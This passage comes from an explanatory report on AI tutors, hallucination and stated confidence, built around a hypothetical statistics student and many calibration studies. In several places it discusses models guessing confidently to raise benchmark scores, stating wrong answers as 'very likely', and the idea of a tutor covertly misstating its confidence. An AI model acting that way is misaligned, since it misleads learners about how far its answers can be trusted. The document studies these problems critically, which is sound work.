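Scores affect how models behave because developers use them to choose training data and methods, and to decide which version of a model to keep. A change that makes a model more honest can look like a step backwards if it lowers the score. Kalai and his colleagues showed this with a simple safeguard: a model answers each question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show the seven-point loss but not the roughly 30-point fall in wrong answers.

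This establishes that the incentive exists, but not how many hallucinations it causes. Kalai and his colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined 63% of the questions. The argument is also about cases where the model has some sign that it may be wrong. A model that had learned the common misreading of p-values from many web pages could repeat it without any such sign.

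### Which questions invite a guess

The incentive explains why a model answers when it is unsure. The uncertainty itself goes back to *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and his colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof rests on the idea that a model that generates only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones. A model that can't sort them reliably will therefore generate some invalid ones. Under the conditions of the proof, its error rate in generating is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting.

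Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much the text has left out. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats each capital many times.

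Most of what Ruth asks about in a first course is widely documented, like the name of a country's capital. Thousands of texts define a reference node, for example. She should be more careful when she asks about facts that few texts mention, like a person's birthday, the date of a minor experiment or the findings of a little-known paper. This rule has exceptions. Kalai and his colleagues point out that models have often invented references to books and articles, even though such references tend to appear in several places. They suggest that a neural network stores these titles less reliably than a database would. Choi and Smith (2026), in *Where LLMs Fail*, add that models present invented sources in the same fluent, authoritative tone as real ones.

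### What a sure-sounding answer is worth

Suppose Ruth's tutor is right 90% of the time, and sounds sure on 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The table shows what happens over 1,000 answers.

| How the tutor sounds | Right | Wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 855 | 60 | 93% |
| Unsure | 45 | 40 | 53% |

An answer that sounds sure is only slightly more trustworthy than an average one, because most wrong answers sound sure too. An answer that sounds unsure should change Ruth's confidence much more, from 90% to 53%, because the tutor is eight times as likely to sound unsure when it is wrong (40%) as when it is right (5%).

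If she looks up the 85 answers where the tutor sounded unsure, she will find 40 of its 100 errors, compared with about eight or nine if she looked up 85 answers at random. She would still miss the 60 errors where the tutor sounded sure, so some random checks remain worthwhile.

A tutor that adds "I may be wrong about this" to every answer leaves the student still 90% confident in each one, so it helps her no more than a tutor that always shows the same percentage.

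Whether she should heed the tutor's hedges depends on the penalty for a mistake. Suppose she can't look anything up and must either accept an answer or leave the question blank. If there is no penalty, she gets 900 points by accepting every answer and 855 by accepting only the sure ones, so she does better by ignoring the hedges. If each mistake loses her 3 points, she gets 900 − 300 = 600 by accepting every answer and 855 − 180 = 675 by accepting only the sure ones. A student taking an online quiz with no penalty for errors gains by guessing, as a model does on a leaderboard that doesn't penalize errors. She has more reason to heed a hedge when she is learning something that the rest of the course builds on.

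Real AI tutors may not give a signal this good. Something inside the model has to differ between its right and wrong answers, its wording has to reflect that difference, and the student has to interpret the wording correctly. If any of these conditions fails, the hedge can be useless.

### Signals inside the model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can look at how much probability it gave its answer. They can also ask it the same question several times and see how much its answers vary.

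One common measure of such a signal is how often it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this measure for several older models in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. A signal based on the probability of the answer scored 66% for GPT-4o on science questions, but only 52% for DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of hard maths word problems. So a model's own probabilities are only sometimes useful for judging whether its answers are right.

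Checking whether two attempts agreed worked better on the obscure questions in SimpleQA. About 53% of GPT-5's answers were right overall, compared with about 75% of those it gave after its two attempts had agreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figure rose from about 72% to 87%. Ruth can use this check by asking for the same fact in two separate conversations, though a tutor can give the same wrong answer both times.

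### Whether the words report the signals

Even if the model's internal signals are good, its wording may not reflect them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises earlier research in which the confidence that models stated in words was less reliable, and more often too high, than the confidence that researchers could recover from the models' probabilities.

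Studies disagree about how bad this is. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found that GPT-4's stated confidence stayed high and hardly varied with task difficulty, while people's confidence fell as tasks got harder. But in one study in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, where the task was to predict future events, ChatGPT and Gemini judged their own accuracy about as well as people did, and only the people were overconfident. The tasks and models differed, so both results could be right.

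A learner would most want to use an AI's stated confidence when the two disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a quiz tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the players answered first and then saw two agents' suggestions with confidence percentages. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was little better than chance at showing who was right. On a question about a figure in a work of art or literature, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

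The organisers chose questions that were hard for machines, so this may exaggerate the problem. But we should expect something like it in general, because many of the answers on which an AI is rightly confident are to easy questions, which a knowledgeable person also gets right. When we look only at disagreements, those questions drop out, and a larger share of the AI's remaining confident answers are wrong. A confidence figure that is reliable over a whole term could therefore mislead Ruth on the evening she disagrees with the AI.

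Duan and colleagues studied words instead of percentages, collecting 115 expressions of uncertainty, such as "almost certain", and the numbers that people attach to them. They then used GPT-4o's right and wrong answers to science questions to work out what number each expression should stand for when that model uses it.

| Expression | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
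|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |

A student who read these expressions normally would trust "very likely" much more than "I think", when she should have done the reverse. The individual values are probably rough. Two other quite different expressions also came out at 36%, and plain "likely" came out at 0%, which suggests that the method had few examples of some expressions to learn from. But the overall problem also appeared on a test of school-level maths problems. Ranking GPT-4o's answers by the ordinary meaning of its hedges would have placed a right answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, compared with 50% for ranking them at random.

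### What readers hear in "likely"

Even if the tutor's wording does report its confidence, a student can misread it. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the numbers that models assigned to 17 expressions of probability with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's numbers differed from people's on 12 of the expressions. For "likely", the median gap was 15 points.

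The finding attracted wider attention in 2026, after *npj Complexity* published the study. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that people read "likely" as a 65% chance and GPT-4 reads it as 80%. Ballon's *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* gives roughly the same figures. If Ruth wants to be at least 75% confident before she accepts an answer, she will reject one that her tutor calls "likely", although the tutor uses the word for a probability of about 80%, which meets her threshold. People and GPT-4 did give the same median probability for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even".

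The gap seems smaller in newer models. Petridis and his colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave slightly higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%, but people have long disagreed about that word.

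Some of the smaller models were much worse. The researchers gave each model a number, asked it for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the first on average. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by nearly 28 points, a larger error than it would have made by answering 50 every time. A university that runs its tutor on a small model to save money shouldn't assume that the tutor's hedges are informative.

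But these tests show what number a model attaches to a word in isolation, not how often its answers are right when it uses that word. GPT-4 gave "almost certain" the same meaning as people do, yet Duan and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-4o, used the phrase on answers that deserved a confidence of only 68%.

### How often the newest models decline

Models have quickly become better at declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% of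 answers right, so its net score must be at least 58 out of 100, even if it got every other question wrong. The company has revised the benchmark since the launch, so the comparison is approximate, but the improvement is large.

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it didn't get right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. If a model with this rate gets 60% of questions right, it will give wrong answers to 4% of the other 40%, or 1.6% of all questions, so about 97% of its answers will be right.

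A model can keep its hallucination rate low by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't mean that it knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Ruth needs a tutor with both high accuracy and a low hallucination rate, but the most accurate model didn't have the lowest hallucination rate.

Her coursework is also much easier than these questions. A closer match is Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Because the test measures whether a model is right every time, that model could get far fewer than 7.6% of Ruth's easy questions wrong. For example, if a test asked each question ten times, a model that was right 99.2% of the time would get about 92% of the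 questions right on all ten attempts. But if 300 students in a class asked such a model the same easy question, two or three might get a wrong answer, and they would have no reason to think it differed from everyone else's.

Neither test measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, does report calibration error, which Kalai and his colleagues noted was above 70% for most models in mid-2025. They also warned against treating this error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score if all its answers were wrong and the worst possible score if they were all right.

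### Getting more honest confidence

One remedy is to tell the model how mistakes will be penalized. Kalai and his colleagues call this an *open rubric*. They added instructions to the SimpleQA questions stating how much credit a model would get for declining to answer, and the models generally declined more often as that credit increased. With a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

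Ruth could try this by asking her tutor to answer only if it is at least 75% sure, but she shouldn't rely on it to comply. With a 3-point penalty for errors, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all had negative scores, which means that fewer than 75% of their answers were right. Their scores were also negative with a 9-point penalty, where they were told to answer only if 90% sure, so fewer than 90% of those answers were right. In both cases, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The researchers ran these tests in February 2026 on questions chosen to be hard, and newer models may do better.

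A university could also correct the model's wording without changing the model. Duan and colleagues' method needs only a few hundred marked answers to learn what level of confidence each expression represents for a particular model. For GPT-4o on two sets of maths problems and one of medical exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points when they used the learned values alone. A further standard correction reduced the gap to under 3 points on average, and to half a point on the school-level maths problems.

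On those same maths problems, though, the learned values were higher for a right answer than a wrong one only about 60% of the time. Correcting the numbers can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model worded its confidence the same way for both.

Training can go further by changing when the model hedges. This requires a reward that is highest on average when the model reports its actual confidence, whatever that is. For example, a model could state a confidence *c* with each answer and lose (1 − c)² points if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If it has a 75% chance of being right and says so, its expected loss is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625, or about 0.19 points. If it claims to be certain, its expected loss is 0.25. Unlike a penalty with a single threshold, this rule rewards a model for distinguishing 80% from 95%.

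*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) instead estimates a model's confidence from its consistency, by comparing its answer with other answers it gives to the same question. It then teaches the model to use the hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, so "likely" should mean the same thing to Ruth as it does in the tutor's reply.

This training still depends on the model's answers varying when they are wrong. If Ruth's tutor confirmed her mistake about p-values every time she asked, the training would teach it to sound certain about that mistake.

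## Experiments with AI that shows uncertainty to learners

If a university can't get a tutor that expresses uncertainty in a way that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, it could at least make its tutor sound less confident. Li and colleagues, who had earlier planted errors in a statistics chatbot, tested this in a second study, published in April 2026. One version of their new chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Another gave shorter replies, because learners who are struggling to follow a long explanation have little attention left for finding mistakes in it.

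Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and her colleagues think expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible. They also advise designers to keep learners engaged with the material even when they turn away from the chatbot, which suggests that some learners used it less. Like the first study, this was a quasi-experiment, so differences between the groups may account for part of the results.

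The shorter replies helped learners notice errors of logic, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasons given for it, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. This makes sense because a reader can find a bad inference within the reply itself, and can do so more easily in three sentences than in three paragraphs. But when the tutor confirmed Ruth's mistake about p-values, the rest of its explanation could have followed logically from the false definition. She would have needed an outside source, such as her textbook or teacher, to discover the mistake, however short the reply was.

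### A hedge on every reply

A tutor that hedges every answer, right or wrong, can make Ruth more doubtful in general, but the hedges can't help her tell which answers to doubt. Whether the added doubt helps her depends on what she does with the answers she doubts.

Suppose a tutor answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a student would normally believe every answer. The tutor's hedging makes her doubt 40 of them. Since she can't tell which answers are wrong, those 40 contain four errors, the same proportion as the rest.

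| What Ruth does | Right answers she believes | Wrong answers she believes | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every reply | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ignores the 40 she doubts | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| Looks up the 40, and her textbook settles 30 | 84 | 6 | 10 |
| Looks up the 40, and her textbook settles all of them | 94 | 6 | 0 |

The learner believes six wrong answers instead of ten, whether she checks the answers she doubts or simply rejects them. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers she believed would record the same improvement in both cases, even if she had also rejected 36 right answers. If some of Li's learners looked things up while others stopped listening to the chatbot, that would explain why its errors did less harm but learning didn't clearly improve.

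*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which hedges such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make people more accurate.

### Disclaimers and warnings

Most chatbots already hedge mildly on every answer by displaying a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a stronger warning in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. The 199 students answered a hard question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check them.

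The tutor handled the question badly. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 after consulting it, while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks and the others lost 0.14. This difference is suggestive, but its p-value of 0.06 falls short of the usual standard for significance. Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

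The students wanted something better than a disclaimer. One wrote that "a % confidence in its answer would be nice". Another wanted a guarantee that the tutor, not the student, would be blamed for any mistakes it caused in an exam.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried a fixed disclaimer on 400 people recruited online. The participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice on the reasoning questions was deliberately wrong about half the time. On those questions, people who saw the disclaimer were better at taking right advice and rejecting wrong advice than people who saw the advice alone, but the disclaimer made no such difference to the jar estimates.

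The result for the reasoning questions is surprising, since the disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The disclaimer may prompt people to reread the argument, and if they find a flaw, they have evidence against that particular answer. A reasoning question gives a careful reader nearly everything she needs to check the answer, whereas looking harder at a photograph of a jar won't reveal the jellybeans in the middle. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a disclaimer should help Ruth with replies she can check and help little with the rest.

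Bo, Wan and Anderson also tried two more elaborate methods. One coloured the words the model had given a low probability, and the other presented the argument without stating the final answer. On the reasoning questions, both made people reject more of the wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more of the right advice, though that difference could be due to chance.

Younger learners may respond to a warning in a way its designers didn't intend. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo who were practising simultaneous equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave them hints and feedback. Twelve randomly chosen pupils in each class saw the message "Maddox can make mistakes, so be careful to read his messages thoughtfully", followed by advice to think critically.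 The others saw "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" Both groups used the same system, and its hints, which the researchers had written in advance, contained no errors.

Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step on average, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups made about the same number of mistakes, and any difference in the time they took could be due to chance. The researchers can't report whether the warning affected learning, because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the final test.

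Nagashima and his colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have doubted a hint and wanted more information, or may have become more aware of their own uncertainty. Either way, they asked the fox for more hints. This did them no harm here, since every hint was right. But if a tutor made mistakes, asking it for more hints would be a poor way to check the earlier ones, for the same reason that Ruth learns little by asking her tutor the same question again. The researchers also acknowledge that pupils who get more hints may be doing less of the work themselves.

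Some warnings have little visible effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated paragraphs of advice with different disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 ratings and was generally high whatever the disclaimer. Even a warning that works at first may stop working. Bo, Wan and Anderson point to *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. An accurate tutor would cause this quickly, since a student who checks ten replies and finds them all correct has a reason to stop checking.

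### Scoring a stated probability

Besides changing how people treat the AI's answers, showing uncertainty might teach them to judge their own. Ruth needs this skill whenever she decides whether her answer to an exercise is good enough to hand in, or whether to stick with it when the tutor disagrees.

The November 2026 preprint *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment with 300 people who had no medical training. They looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half the cells were blasts.

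The researchers scored the answers with the *Brier score*, which uses the same squared penalty that could train a model to report its confidence honestly. Count a blast as 1 and any other cell as 0. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It divides into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Uncertainty* depends only on how common blasts are, and is 0.25 when they make up half the cells. *Resolution* measures how well a person's probabilities separate blasts from other cells. *Reliability* measures calibration. With the cells grouped by the probability the person stated, it is the average squared gap between that probability and the actual share of blasts in each group. Despite its name, reliability is an error, so a perfectly calibrated person scores 0.

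A hypothetical novice sorts 100 cells into two equal piles, "probably a blast" and "probably not", and correctly labels 70% of each pile. The table shows how her score depends on the probabilities she assigns to the two piles.

| Probabilities she states for the two piles | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
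| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 50% for every cell | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

She sorts equally well in the first three rows. But if she states 90% and 10%, she is so overconfident that she scores no better than someone who answers 50% every time.

### One classifier, three displays

In the experiment, participants studied 40 examples and then judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each. Next they judged another 100, seeing an AI's prediction after each. The AI classified about 94% of the cells correctly, and the researchers told participants this. Finally, participants judged new cells without feedback or AI.

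All participants saw the same predictions, but in different displays. One group saw the AI's original percentages, which were too cautious given its accuracy. The researchers had trained it to predict the average probability stated by skilled people, so its percentages reflected something like their level of doubt. Another group saw percentages the researchers had corrected to match the AI's accuracy. For more than 80% of cells, the corrected figure was at least 90% or at most 10%. The remaining participants saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

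Only the cautious percentages improved people's calibration. In the group that saw them, the average reliability error fell from about 0.06 before people saw the AI to 0.04 in the final test. In the other two groups it stayed at roughly 0.06 or 0.07. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency, which is the square root of this error, shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Participants could win a $4 bonus, with a chance equal to 1 minus their Brier score, so better calibration alone was worth about 8 cents on average.

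This seems to have happened because the participants began far too sure of themselves. They classified only about 70% of cells correctly, yet almost half the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. An AI that is right 94% of the time can honestly state extreme probabilities, but a novice who copies its confidence will be badly overconfident. If she states 94% when she is right 70% of the time, her reliability error is 0.24², or about 0.06. The cautious AI happened to show confidence closer to what the participants' own performance justified.

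If that is why the display worked, it could harm other students. It would have reinforced the underconfidence of a student who is right 90% of the time but never says she is more than 70% sure.

The participants also didn't learn which cells were hard. Their accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear advantage for any display. The researchers also corrected everyone's stated probabilities mathematically before comparing the early and late judgements. This correction cancels a general shift towards 50%, so any remaining improvement must come from better distinguishing easy cells from hard ones. They found only a slight improvement, and it was no greater in the groups that saw percentages than in the group that saw words. The cautious display therefore lowered people's confidence in themselves in general without showing them where to lower it most, which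 is roughly how a constant hedge affects their trust in a tutor.

### From cell images to a tutor's replies

A classifier gives one probability for one yes-or-no question, but Ruth's tutor writes several paragraphs. The tutor may be right about what a p-value assumes, wrong about what it measures and vague about when to use it, so a single percentage for the whole reply can't show her which sentence to doubt.

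In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested showing uncertainty for parts of an answer. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and a comparison group saw no uncertainty. Participants could follow links or search the web before they answered.

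More detail about the AI's uncertainty did not make people more careful. People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than the comparison group did. Those who saw a score for each step checked less elsewhere, as if the scores were a substitute. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, though the questions may have been too hard.

The word highlights showed how much probability the model assigned to each word, not how likely the claim was to be true, a problem the cell classifier doesn't have. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" when either word would do, and assign high probability to a false date. A student who sees two highlighted words in a paragraph may also assume the rest is reliable, which would explain why people agreed more.

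The cell experiment tested people's confidence in their own judgements once they no longer had the AI. It did not test whether the percentages helped them decide when to believe the AI, which is the help Ruth needs when she reads a reply. Participants also judged every cell before they saw the AI's prediction, so they always had a probability of their own to compare with it. Ruth often consults her tutor because she has no answer yet. If she reads its explanation first, she may never find out how sure she would have been without it.

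The researchers warn that they studied only one visual task, recruited people online, and tested them in the same session. Nobody knows whether the improvement would last a week or carry over from cells to a subject like statistics.

### Learning to read an AI's confidence

A tutor's confidence may not need to be accurate if students can learn to interpret it, just as people learn to hear "definitely" as "probably" from a friend who says it about everything. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI's confidence in this way.

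In one experiment, 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then stated which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants had to decide whether it was right. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

The AI was right half the time in every version of the task. Its answer was more likely right than wrong when it stated confidence above 50% in the standard version, 75% in the overconfident version, and 25% in the underconfident version. In the reversed version, the AI was right more often when it stated low confidence.

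| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw an AI that consistently overstated or understated its confidence eventually judged it as well as people who saw the standard AI. People had much more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed, so that it was higher for worse answers. Over the last 20 rounds, 44% of them still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. A language model's wording can also be partly reversed, as when GPT-4o's answers were worse with "very likely" than with "I think".

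These conditions were unusually good for learning. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who interpreted it perfectly could have been correct 97% of the time. The AI also made about 25 errors to learn from in 50 rounds, whereas a tutor that is right 90% of the time would make five.

Above all, participants found out at once whether the AI had been right. Ruth usually doesn't, so she could misjudge how reliable her tutor's stated confidence is. Say that her tutor marks 100 replies as 90% certain but only 70 are right. If she notices 15% of the 30 errors, the share that the statistics learners reported, she will catch four or five. The tutor will seem to have been right about 95 times, so she will think the 90% figure is too low when it is too high. Checking 20 of those replies at random would correct her impression, since about six would be wrong.

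### Truthful confidence and confidence chosen to teach

Accurate confidence helps students while they are using an AI. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles and then reconsider each answer after seeing a simulated AI's advice, which was labelled with high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the advice was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only two points when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence.

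No real tutor could match the helpful version, because it would need to know which of its answers were wrong. Even a well-calibrated tutor is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. So 20 points is more like an upper limit than a prediction. But the experiment shows that people act on stated confidence and do worse when it is misleading.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) reports that people can make better decisions when an AI appears more confident than it should, presumably because they otherwise give good advice too little weight. It also raises the question of whether this misleads users, and cautions that the methods are not suitable for practical use. A designer could therefore find evidence for overstating a tutor's confidence to get better answers now, stating it accurately, or understating it to improve students' judgement later.

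Understating the tutor's confidence without telling students could lead them to get more answers wrong. In the earlier exercises, Ruth is right 60% of the time and the tutor 95%. If the tutor displayed 70% to set her a good example of caution, she would reason well from the false figure her university had given her, but would override the tutor on far too little evidence. She would keep her own answer whenever she reread her working and found no mistake, and would get 86 questions right out of 100 instead of 95.

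The cell researchers reject this use of their results, writing that the findings do "not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty." They want the AI's real, calibrated probability to remain available, and any version altered for teaching to be explicit, limited to that purpose and subject to oversight. Their participants knew the AI was about 94% accurate, so they at least had a reason to suspect that its cautious percentages were too low.

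Secrecy would also undermine the tutor's value as a source. Ruth can use a percentage as evidence only if it depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Once she learns that her tutor adjusts its percentages for her own good, she can't tell whether a low figure means that the answer is doubtful or that the tutor lowered it to correct for her overconfidence. A constant, published adjustment would be less of a problem, because she could convert the figures back, as the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to do. But she may then lose the lesson in caution. Nobody has yet tested whether learners still become better calibrated when they know that the percentages are understated.

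A tutor may not need to understate its confidence. If the cautious percentages helped because they were close to the confidence that novices' own accuracy justified, a tutor could show that accuracy directly. It could ask Ruth how sure she is of her answer, then tell her that it is 95% confident in its own and that students at her stage who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time. Both figures would be true, and she could use the first to judge the tutor's answer and the second to judge her own. A university could collect the second figure from earlier classes, so Ruth would not have to answer the hundred or more questions it often takes to measure one person's calibration.

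This is only a proposal, and a figure for the whole class would still be wrong for an unusually good or weak student. Like the cell display, it would also adjust only a student's general level of confidence. To learn which of her answers to doubt more, she would probably need a tutor that responds to her particular mistakes, which the cell researchers suggest trying next.

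## Two university chatbots judged by Tanchuk and Taylor's criteria

Ruth can't carry out many of the remedies discussed so far alone. She can't correct a model's wording, choose the warnings it displays or collect accuracy figures from earlier classes. Tanchuk and Taylor (2025) argue in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* that responsibility for trust in AI tutors should be shared. Students should assess a tutor critically, but everyone involved also has a duty to help improve the *epistemic environment*, the surroundings in which students form their beliefs. In Ruth's case, this duty falls on her, her classmates, her teachers, the tutor's developer and the university that supplies it.

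Tanchuk and Taylor propose five criteria for judging how much a source deserves to be believed: epistemic motivation, inclusivity, accountability, accuracy and reciprocal transparency. The criteria apply to people, tools and institutions, and are meant to guide both designers and users of a tutor.

### The five criteria in Ruth's course

*Epistemic motivation* concerns whether a source cares about getting things right. If Ruth's university adopted its tutor to shorten the queue outside her lecturer's office, the university may be satisfied with a shorter queue even if the tutor's answers are poor. *Epistemic inclusivity* concerns whose knowledge and questions count. In the statistics experiment with planted errors, people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors, so a university that just waits for complaints will hear too little from them.

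*Epistemic accountability* requires someone to answer for mistakes. If Ruth's teacher finds that the tutor confirmed a false reading of p-values, somebody should find out which other students got the same reply, tell them and try to fix the problem. *Epistemic accuracy* is how often the tutor is right, in Ruth's case about introductory statistics and circuits. *Reciprocal epistemic transparency* requires the university and its students to share information with each other. The university could publish its test results, and students could report where the tutor misled them. A university that studies its students' conversations but keeps its test results private would meet only half of this criterion.

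Only one of the five criteria measures how often the tutor is right. The others affect whether it will stay right and whether anyone will notice if it doesn't. If nobody is accountable for an accurate tutor, an update could make it less accurate and students might keep trusting it for months.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues, all at Google, say the AI system itself should have three properties. The first is demonstrable competence. They want experts to set minimum standards for each subject and test systems against them before wide release, including with questions designed to make the systems fail. A competent system should also distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. Demonstrable competence is close to Tanchuk and Taylor's criterion of accuracy, but it also requires someone to have shown that the system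 is competent.

The second property is *falsifiability*, which means that a system presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. It should be able to list its evidence and state what would make its conclusion fail. When Ruth's tutor misread the p-value, it could itself have offered the coin-toss test that would have exposed the mistake. Marchal and her colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or became more trusting just because they were given an explanation.

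The third is epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as truthfulness, humility about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise a mistaken view. This resembles Tanchuk and Taylor's motivation criterion, but Marchal and her colleagues look only at how the system behaves, so they don't need to settle whether a machine can have motives. They leave accountability mostly to the institutions around the system. Scientists are more credible because other people review their work and penalise dishonesty. Marchal and her colleagues want something similar for AI, including public records of important model updates and retractions of false output.

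### A chatbot that answers from course material

NeuroBot TA is an AI teaching assistant for a neuroscience and neurology course at Dartmouth's medical school. Thomas Thesen, who teaches the course, built it with Soo Hwan Park, a former student. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, a method that gives a language model relevant documents to answer from.

In a typical system of this kind, software divides the textbook, slides and other material into short passages. It represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a student asks a question, the software turns the question into a list in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists. It then sends those passages to the language model along with the question and an instruction to base the answer on them.

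This gives Ruth a better reason to believe a tutor's answers, because drawing on a textbook that experts wrote and checked can make them more reliable. But they can still be wrong. Suppose she asks her question about p-values again. The closest passage in her textbook may well be a warning that begins, "Many students believe that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true." The software has found the right page, but a model that misreads the passage, or receives only its first sentence, could still confirm her mistake.

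If Ruth saw the source passage and read on, she could catch this mistake without understanding the theory of p-values, because the next sentence of her textbook contradicts the tutor. EduBot, a tutor described in *Artificial intelligence and its influence on student engagement in higher education*, displays the source passage with its answers. But a tutor that answers from her textbook isn't an independent source. If the textbook contains an error, the tutor will probably repeat it.

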